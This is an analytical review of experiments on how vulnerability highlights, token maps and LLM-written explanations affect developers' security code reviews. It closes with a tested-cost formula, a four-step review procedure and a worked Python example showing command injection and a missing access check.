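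People who sort security warnings want similar things. Ning asked 15 professionals to go through static-analysis warnings using probability scores, and all of them also wanted to see the source code and the severity. The random forest that produced the scores relied heavily on historical data about the project, so the participants were trying to check the scores with evidence that had contributed little to them. This is a good reason for a display to state what its scores are based on.

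*Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) reports on a workshop with practitioners about written explanations of warnings. The researchers had already shortened the explanations after an earlier study, but the participants still found them too long. They asked for a short summary at the top and for markers showing which part of the text answers which question. They valued a view of the data flow but couldn't always see how the text related to it. Colour could help show this connection, which is easier than using it to find the flaw. Each sentence could be linked to the code it describes, so that selecting the sentence highlights the right lines.

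Preferences are weak evidence of what works, though. The practitioners in the 2026 survey preferred the long text but did best with the short one. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiment, four people rated the edit highlights as more useful but ranked the generation-probability tool higher overall. The overall rankings seem to reflect how good the model's solution was for each problem. One participant described the generation-probability tool as "reasonable code and bad highlights".

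### Tools with several features

The DeepVulGuard study had the most realistic setting, because the 17 Microsoft developers used the tool on their own projects. It is a good source on what bothered them, but it can't show whether they found more flaws with the tool, because no comparison group reviewed the same code without it.

In *Large Language Models for Secure Code Assessment*, Dozono, Gasiba and Stocco (2026) tested CodeGuardian, a Visual Studio Code extension that detects vulnerabilities with language models, on 22 professional developers. Developers with the extension were twice as accurate as the control group at classifying flaws by type. They also took half as long according to the abstract, or 60% less time according to the introduction.

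It is unclear how much of the gain reflects better reviewing, because developers can score well by copying the flaw type the tool gives, as long as it is correct. The paper also tested six language models on 189 vulnerable and 189 clean snippets. GPT-4o achieved the highest F1 score, with 97% recall and 72% precision, which means it flagged about 183 of the vulnerable snippets and 71 of the clean ones (183 / 0.72 − 183). A developer who copied its verdicts would be right about nearly all the vulnerable code but wrong about 38% of the clean code, so the tool's apparent usefulness depends heavily on the mix of code in the test.

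In *Interpretable Vulnerability Detection Reports*, Mamede, Campos and colleagues changed how a tool presents its findings without changing how it detects flaws. Their program SecGen uses a language model to turn the output of CodeQL, a widely used static analyser, into a structured report. The report first gives the type of flaw, its severity and the line. It then explains what is wrong, why it matters and how an attacker could exploit it, describes the path of the data and proposes a fix. In an experiment, 25 developers each used several kinds of report. They needed 67% as much time with SecGen as with reports from CodeQL and Amazon Q, and they wrote more correct fixes. The advantage held at different levels of security experience.

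This experiment probably says more about text than about highlighting. In the example that the paper prints, a C function returns the address of memory that is no longer valid once the function ends. CodeQL's own report already points to the right line, with the message "May return stack-allocated memory from pwd". SecGen adds an explanation and a patch. If this example is typical, the developers knew the location either way and benefited from the rest, though some of the benefit may have come simply from pasting in the patch. (Neither report mentions that the function also generates a password with `rand()`, a source of random numbers too predictable for that purpose.)

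The experiment by Islam and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of a highlight. Their tool, T5-RCGCN, marks a suspected root cause as well as the vulnerable line. The research involved 56 junior developers. In the first phase, 23 computer science students, only one of whom had taken a security course, wrote C functions for a grocery store's management system. Each function was prone to a particular flaw, such as a number too large for its variable, and the instructions didn't mention security. Participants who then used existing tools secured only 36.2% of the vulnerable code. Many said they couldn't tell which code had caused the problem, which gave the researchers the idea of marking it.

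The later comparison tested this idea. Both groups saw the vulnerable line and the type of flaw, and the T5-RCGCN group also saw the root cause and a description. The benefit therefore comes from marking a second place and adding some text, since both groups had the vulnerable line highlighted. The size of the benefit is unclear. According to the abstract, the tool improved developers' ability to secure code by 28.9%, but the figure in the introduction is 24%. It is also unclear whether these are percentage points. If the starting point was 36.2%, an improvement of 28.9% could mean a rise to 46.7% (relative) or to 65.1% (percentage points).

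Islam and colleagues also tested whether the developers had learned anything by having them secure code afterwards without a tool. Those who had used T5-RCGCN improved more than the others, by 17.0% according to the abstract and 9% according to the introduction. Studies of review speed would miss this benefit. If it holds up, showing beginners the cause of a flaw could be worth some extra reading time.

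The table sets the six studies side by side.

| Study | Task | Participants | Source of the highlights | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Debeyan and colleagues | Confirm and fix flaws | 99 practitioners | "Vulnerable lines", origin not stated in the abstract | Flaw type, short text, long text | All four forms helped, short text most |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Repair faulty solutions | 30 programmers | Generation probability, or edits by earlier participants | No highlights | Only predicted edits helped, mainly with speed |
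| Steenhoek and colleagues | Check alerts in their own projects | 17 developers | DeepVulGuard's model | None | Many complaints about missing context and incomplete marking |
| Dozono and colleagues | Identify types of flaw | 22 developers | CodeGuardian's language model | Control group | Twice the accuracy in half the time or less |
| Mamede and colleagues | Understand and fix flaws | 25 developers | Lines reported by CodeQL | CodeQL and Amazon Q reports | 67% of the time, more correct fixes |
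| Islam and colleagues | Secure vulnerable C code | 56 junior developers in all phases | T5-RCGCN, including a root cause | Vulnerable line and flaw type only | 24% or 28.9% improvement |

None of these studies gave security reviewers the same code with and without a detector's token map and changed nothing else.

### How many reviews such an experiment needs

Suppose reviewers find 40% of flaws without a map, and a developer wants to know whether a map raises this to 55%. The usual formula for the number of reviews in each group is

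n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The number 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive result to 5%, counting differences in both directions. The number 0.84 gives the experiment a power of 80%, which means an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The result is

n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.0225 ≈ 170

The experiment therefore needs about 170 independent reviews of vulnerable code with the map and 170 without it. Detecting a smaller effect takes many more reviews, about 380 per group for a rise from 40% to 50% and over 1,500 per group for a rise from 40% to 45%.

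With only 30 reviews per group, the chance of detecting the rise from 40% to 55% is about 22%. The observed difference would have to be at least 25 points to be significant, so any significant result would exaggerate the real effect of 15 points. Dramatic improvements reported by small studies may therefore be exaggerated. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiment, if each attempt simply passed or failed the tests, confirming a difference between 38.3% and 50.0% would take about 280 people in each of two separate groups. Their design needs fewer because everyone used every display, but 30 participants were still too few to conclude that highlights don't affect correctness.

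"Independent" is an important condition. Ten reviews by one person are worth less than ten reviews by ten people, because a skilled reviewer tends to do well on all of them. The number of reviews has to grow by the factor

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of reviews per person and ρ measures how similar one person's results are, from 0 for not at all to 1 for identical. With ten reviews each and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. Each group then needs 323 reviews, or 33 people. This is far more practical than recruiting 340 reviewers for one function each, and letting everyone work with and without the map on different functions would reduce the number further.

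The functions need to vary too, because if all 33 reviewers in a group look at the same ten flaws, the result may depend on one or two that the map happens to colour well. Results from a larger set, with different reviewers given different parts, would generalise better to new code. The map should also come from a real detector, with its mistakes left in, run on projects absent from its training data.

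The experiment also has to include clean functions, not just the 170 reviews of flawed ones. Suppose a group without the map reports 40 of 100 flawed functions and 20 of 100 clean ones, and a group with the map reports 55 and 35. The map raised the share of flaws found from 40% to 55%, but the share of reports that were correct fell from 67% to 61%. The colour may just have made reviewers more suspicious of all code, flawed or clean.

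A third group could review code with the same amount of colour on randomly chosen tokens. If the random colour helped as much as the detector's map, the benefit would come from slowing people down or making them more alert. An eye tracker would record which lines the reviewers read, which can't be determined from their reports alone.

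## Reviewing with a map without neglecting the unmarked code

Until somebody runs such an experiment, each team has to judge for itself whether a map does more good than harm. Accurate colouring can speed up the search, but a reviewer who studies the coloured code has less attention left for flaws in the uncoloured code.

### How many flaws a map has to colour

Let b be the chance that a reviewer finds a flaw unaided, h the chance when the map colours it, and u the chance when the map colours other code instead. If the map colours a share c of all flaws, the reviewer finds this share of them:

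c × h + (1 − c) × u

This is more than b only if

c > (b − u) / (h − u)

With b = 0.50, h = 0.70 and u = 0.35, the map has to colour more than 0.15 / 0.35 = 43% of the flaws. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured all three for security reviewers using a token map. (The previous section's 25% comes from the same formula, with 0.40, 0.70 and 0.30.)

| Unaided (b) | Flaw coloured (h) | Other code coloured (u) | Share of flaws the map must colour |
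|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 43% |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 27% |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 60% |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 20% |

If reviewers read the blank code as carefully as they would without a map, u equals b, and the map helps no matter how few flaws it colours. A team can therefore make a mediocre map worth using by keeping u high, without changing the tool. DeepVulGuard's recall of 32% would be too low in the first row of the table but high enough in the last.

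Lowering the threshold raises c, but it also colours more harmless code, so each mark is less informative and h falls. If the map colours everything, h is no better than b. The formula leaves out false alarms and the reviewer's time, which a team has to weigh separately.

A reviewer can miss a flaw even when it is correctly marked. *Explaining Software Fault Predictions to Spreadsheet Users* (Mukhtar, Hofer and colleagues) cites earlier research suggesting that programmers may not recognise a faulty statement even when a debugging tool has pointed to it.

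### What happens to flaws without a mark

The closest evidence on u comes from ordinary code review, with written comments instead of colours. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 issues in six small programs, each written in both Java and Python. Most of the issues concerned structure or documentation, and the rest were bugs. The researchers analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. A third of the reviews started from scratch. Another third started from a review by GPT-4, whose comments the developer could keep, change or delete. The last third started from comments that the researchers had written on every planted issue and presented as an AI's work.

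Developers who reviewed code from scratch found a median of half the planted issues. Those who started from GPT-4's reviews had the same median, although these reviews already included 42% of the planted issues on average. They kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised but added hardly any of the planted ones it had missed.

These figures allow a rough estimate of u. If the developers also kept 89% of the planted issues that GPT-4 had found, those issues account for 0.42 × 0.89 = 0.37, or 37 of the 50 percentage points. The other 13 points come from the 58% of issues that GPT-4 missed, so u is about 0.13 / 0.58 = 22%, compared with 50% for b. The real drop from b to u may be smaller, because the estimate mixes medians with averages and GPT-4 may have missed the harder issues, which developers working alone would also have found less often.

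The developers in the two groups commented on a similar number of lines per review, but those who started from GPT-4's comments tended to choose the same lines. As a group they covered 371 different lines, compared with 484 for those who started from scratch. This overlap matters when two people review the same code. With the figures in the first row of the table and a map exactly at the break-even point of 43%, a single reviewer finds 50% of the flaws with or without the map. Two reviewers working independently without it find 1 − 0.5² = 75% between them. If both use the map, they find 91% of the coloured flaws but only 58% of the others, or 72% of all flaws. If only one uses it, the total is 75% again, so a team of two should give a map of this quality to at most one reviewer.

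Highlighted words had a similar effect in Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*. Each of 480 people read 48 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and guessed how many other readers had called each one toxic. People who read plain text missed 27.6% of the toxic comments, compared with 35.3% for people who saw a model's highlights but not its verdict. The model highlighted little or nothing in comments that it rated harmless, and the participants probably took the lack of colour as a sign that a comment was harmless.

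The increase in misses is an average over all toxic comments, so it was probably larger for those without highlights. The model caught about 60% of the toxic comments, well above the illustrative 43%, but people still found fewer with its help than without it. However, Carton and colleagues deliberately chose many comments that the model had misjudged, so a more accurate model might have done less harm.

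Reviewers' attention also depends on the order of the files. Tufano and colleagues summarise an experiment with 106 participants in which reviewers were more likely to find a bug in the files they inspected first. A display that sorts files from most to least suspicious puts unmarked files last, where a tired reviewer is least likely to find bugs that the map didn't mark.

Reviewers may not notice that they are neglecting unmarked code. In the experiment with GPT-4, developers rated their confidence in their review at 3.5 out of 5 when they started from scratch and 3.7 when they started from GPT-4's comments, a difference that was not significant. Asking reviewers whether the map distracts them will therefore reveal little about u.

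### Where marks and colours helped

Marks can also help a great deal. When the comments in Tufano and colleagues' experiment covered every planted issue, the developers usually reported all of them, so h was close to 1. But the comments didn't save time, even though they were correct and included written explanations, which made them more informative than a shade. The median review took 50 minutes with the complete comments, 42 with GPT-4's and 37 from scratch, probably because the developers had to read and check each comment, though none of these differences was significant. A manager therefore can't count on a map to shorten reviews.

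*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports that colouring doubtful numbers in an AI search tool's answers helped people make better decisions. In the second experiment, 120 people used the tool to find out which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. The tool usually answered the first two comparisons correctly but often gave a wrong measurement in the third. Only 26% of participants chose the right car in the third comparison without colour. The share was 53% when the tool showed numbers with a generation probability of 50% or less in red, and 58% when it also showed the other numbers in green. Accuracy on the first two comparisons was high with and without colour.

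The colour helped because it prompted people to check. Some participants put the whole comparison into their first question. Of the 19 who did this without colour, only two asked a useful follow-up question, compared with 15 of 31 with colour in the third comparison. Generation probability had been nearly useless to the programmers who repaired Codex's solutions, but here it coloured only measurements, which people could check with one more question.

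This is good evidence for a high h, but the experiment didn't test u. The researchers set up the search tool to put low-confidence marks on the errors, and they didn't test whether a wrong number in green would mislead people more than one without colour. Participants rated the tool about equally reliable with and without colour, so the marks changed their behaviour more than their opinion of the tool.

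In an older experiment, *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) coloured each word of a text by its rank among a language model's predictions: green for the ten most likely words, then yellow, red and purple for less likely ones. Texts by language models were mostly green and yellow, while texts by people contained more red and purple. Thirty-five students had 90 seconds per text to decide whether a person had written it. They were right 54.2% of the time without the colours and 72.3% with them.

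Some of that gain may come from practice, since the coloured texts always came second, after a short tutorial. The result is also tied to the models of that time. The survey *Machine Generated Text* (2022) reports that untrained readers did no better than chance on text from GPT-3, a later model, and *DeepTrust* (2022) notes that GLTR works less well on text from models other than BERT and GPT-2. The difference in task matters more for code review. The students judged the mix of colours over a whole text, so they had no unmarked passage to neglect, whereas a security reviewer has to find one particular place in the code.

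The highlights in the toxicity experiment had benefits too. They lowered the share of harmless comments that people called toxic from 17.9% to 13.3%. Showing the model's verdict alone raised the average time per comment from 10.2 to 11.9 seconds, and adding highlights brought it back to 10.0. Overall accuracy did not change significantly. A reviewer who mainly has to clear a long list of alerts may value these effects more than one who has to find every flaw.

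Highlights from a simple list of toxic words worked about as well as those from the neural network, so a buyer should also compare a vulnerability map with a plain search for risky calls such as `shell=True` and `strcpy`.

### How readers misjudge the shades

All this assumes that people read the colours as the designer intended. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*. They showed people sentences with words in different shades of red and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one of the words had been to the model. In the first study, 50 people rated a word in each of 150 English sentences. The shades were random, so a word's colour did not depend on its meaning.

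The shade had by far the strongest effect on the ratings. But among words with the same shade, longer ones got higher ratings, up to about eight letters. The researchers suspect this is because longer words have a larger coloured area. Word length also affected ratings in a second study with German sentences and in a third whose shades came from integrated gradients.

In code, a single character may be the whole flaw, such as `<=` in place of `<`, while harmless names like `subprocess.run` take up much more space. If word length affects how people read highlighted code as well, reviewers will pay too much attention to the long names. Schuff and colleagues removed the effect of word length by showing the values as bars instead of coloured backgrounds. An editor could do something similar with equal-sized marks in the margin.

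People's own opinions also affected their ratings. One participant gave a full stop a 3 despite its red colour, because they didn't see why a full stop would be important. In the first study, participants rated strongly positive or negative words higher than neutral ones with the same shade. A security reviewer may likewise take a dark `strcpy` seriously and ignore an equally dark comma or bracket, although the bracket may be where a condition goes wrong.

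Ratings also depended on the other colours in the sentence and rose as the study went on. Some participants treated a very light shade as no colour. Designers who want low scores to stay visible should therefore make the lightest shade clearly different from the background.

*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced several of these effects with Wikipedia texts, including the effects of word length and position in the series. Both studies measured how important people thought a word was to a model, so they don't show how often such errors lead a reviewer to miss a flaw.

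### The cheap alternative of asking for security

A map should be compared with simpler ways of directing attention. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 developers to review a 160-line Java change that managed user registration. The change had two flaws. It wrote the user's private data to a log file when a database error occurred, and it protected passwords with MD5, a hash function that attackers can break quickly.

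The developers were randomly divided into four groups. One got no special instructions, and another was told to look for security issues. The other two were also told to look for security issues, but one got a general checklist with 22 items and the other got a checklist with seven items chosen to fit the change.

| Instructions | Developers | Found the logging flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
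| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with the general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with the tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints 61% in the last cell, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

Asking developers to look for security problems had a large effect, and neither checklist added a significant improvement. With about 40 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Many developers who overlooked the MD5 flaw said they lacked the knowledge. A checklist, like a coloured token, is of limited use to someone who doesn't know why the code is dangerous.

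Detection was about 4.4 times as probable when developers were told to look for security issues, not eight times, as the abstract says. Counting both flaws together, developers without the instruction found 8 of a possible 66 (12%), and those with it found 44 of 82 (54%). The abstract's figure is an odds ratio, since the odds rose from 8:58 to 44:38, a factor of about eight.

A map that marks vulnerabilities also reminds people to think about security, so a test that compares it with an ordinary review would attribute the reminder's effect to the colours. Braz and colleagues' figures suggest that the reminder's effect could be larger than that of the colours. The comparison group should therefore get the same security instruction without the map. If the instruction raises b to 0.54 while h and u stay at 0.70 and 0.35, the map has to colour 54% of the flaws, rather than 43%, to break even.

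The instruction also applies to the whole change, so it doesn't favour some lines over others. Security specialists will gain less from it because they already look for flaws. The experiment measured only whether people found the two flaws, so the instruction may have caused extra false alarms that went unrecorded.

### A review procedure

The following procedure is meant to help reviewers benefit from the highlighting without neglecting the unhighlighted code. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the evidence for some steps is indirect.

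1. Read the code once without colour, looking for security flaws, and note everything suspicious. The instruction to look for security comes from Braz and colleagues' experiment. The order follows the advice of Tufano and colleagues, who recommend using an automated review only after a manual one. They based this on how strongly GPT-4's comments had steered people and did not test the order itself. Carton and colleagues also expect less bias if people decide before they see the model's output, but point out that this gives up much of the time saved. If there is too much code for a full reading, set aside a fixed part of the session for unmarked code and don't leave it until the end.

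2. Turn on the colour and, at each coloured place, trace the data in and out. Find out where the values come from, who can control them and what the program does with them. DeepVulGuard's users attributed about half of the alerts they discussed to missing context, which the marked line alone can't supply. Read the whole statement and its neighbours, since the colour often falls beside the flaw and long words look more important than they are.

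3. Write down the suspected flaw in a sentence before accepting it. The sentence should name what an attacker controls, how it reaches the dangerous code and what damage follows. If the reviewer can't complete it, the mark isn't yet a finding.

4. Log every false alarm and every flaw that the map left blank, including flaws that turn up after the review. Also note whether the reviewer found each flaw before or after turning on the colour.

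The third step is an extrapolation, because it rests on studies in which people received explanations. Mukhtar and colleagues showed 120 spreadsheet users a sheet with three faulty formulas, all correctly marked, and asked them to describe in their own words why each formula might be wrong. Well-designed, plain-language explanations helped more than a bare suspicion score. They also raised trust in the tool, which was deserved in this case because every mark was right. In *BiasX* (2023), a content moderation study with over 450 participants, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues found that expert-written explanations improved results on hard toxic examples by 7.2%, compared with only 2.4% for machine-written ones. The advantage of having reviewers write their own sentence is that they must work it out from the code, and a colleague can check it.

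A team can use the log to estimate c for its own code. Suppose reviewers find 20 flaws before they turn on the colour, and the map colours 9 of them. The map's coverage is then about 45%, although with so few flaws the true share could be anywhere from 26% to 66%. The estimate is probably somewhat high, because flaws that are easy for people to find may also be easy for the classifier to find. A team that turned on the colour first couldn't make this estimate, because the map would have influenced which flaws people found.

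### The procedure on six lines of code

This function from the photo website shows a visitor small previews of an album. The blocks in the margin are the map's marks.

```
1       def show_album(request):
2  ███      subprocess.run("date >> visits.log", shell=True)
3           album = find_album(request.args["album"])
4           size = request.args["size"]
5  ███      subprocess.run(f"make-previews {album.id} {size}", shell=True)
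6           return album.previews
```

The reviewer first reads the function with the marks hidden. The visitor supplies two values, the album number and the size. The reviewer follows the album number into `find_album` and sees that it returns the album with that number without checking who is asking. No other code checks this either. The reviewer writes, "A visitor who changes the album number in the address can see someone else's private photos." Suppose the reviewer then runs out of concentration and doesn't follow `size` any further.

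With the marks visible, the reviewer starts with line 2. Its command is a fixed string that appends the date to a log file, and no input from the visitor reaches it. The reviewer tries to write down an attack but can't name anything an attacker controls, so the mark is a false alarm. Using `shell=True` is still a bad habit, which the reviewer can mention to the programmer separately.

On line 5, `album.id` is a number from the site's own database, but `size` comes straight from the request on line 4. The reviewer writes, "A visitor who enters `small; rm -rf photos` as the size can delete the photos directory." This mark is correct, and it led the reviewer to a flaw they had missed on the first reading. The fix is the same as for `make_thumbnail`, and the function should also accept only a few known sizes.

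The log now contains one correct mark, one false alarm and one flaw that the map couldn't mark because it is a missing check. A reviewer who had started with the colours would have confirmed line 5, dismissed line 2 and perhaps moved on to the next function, leaving every private album open to anyone who could guess its number.
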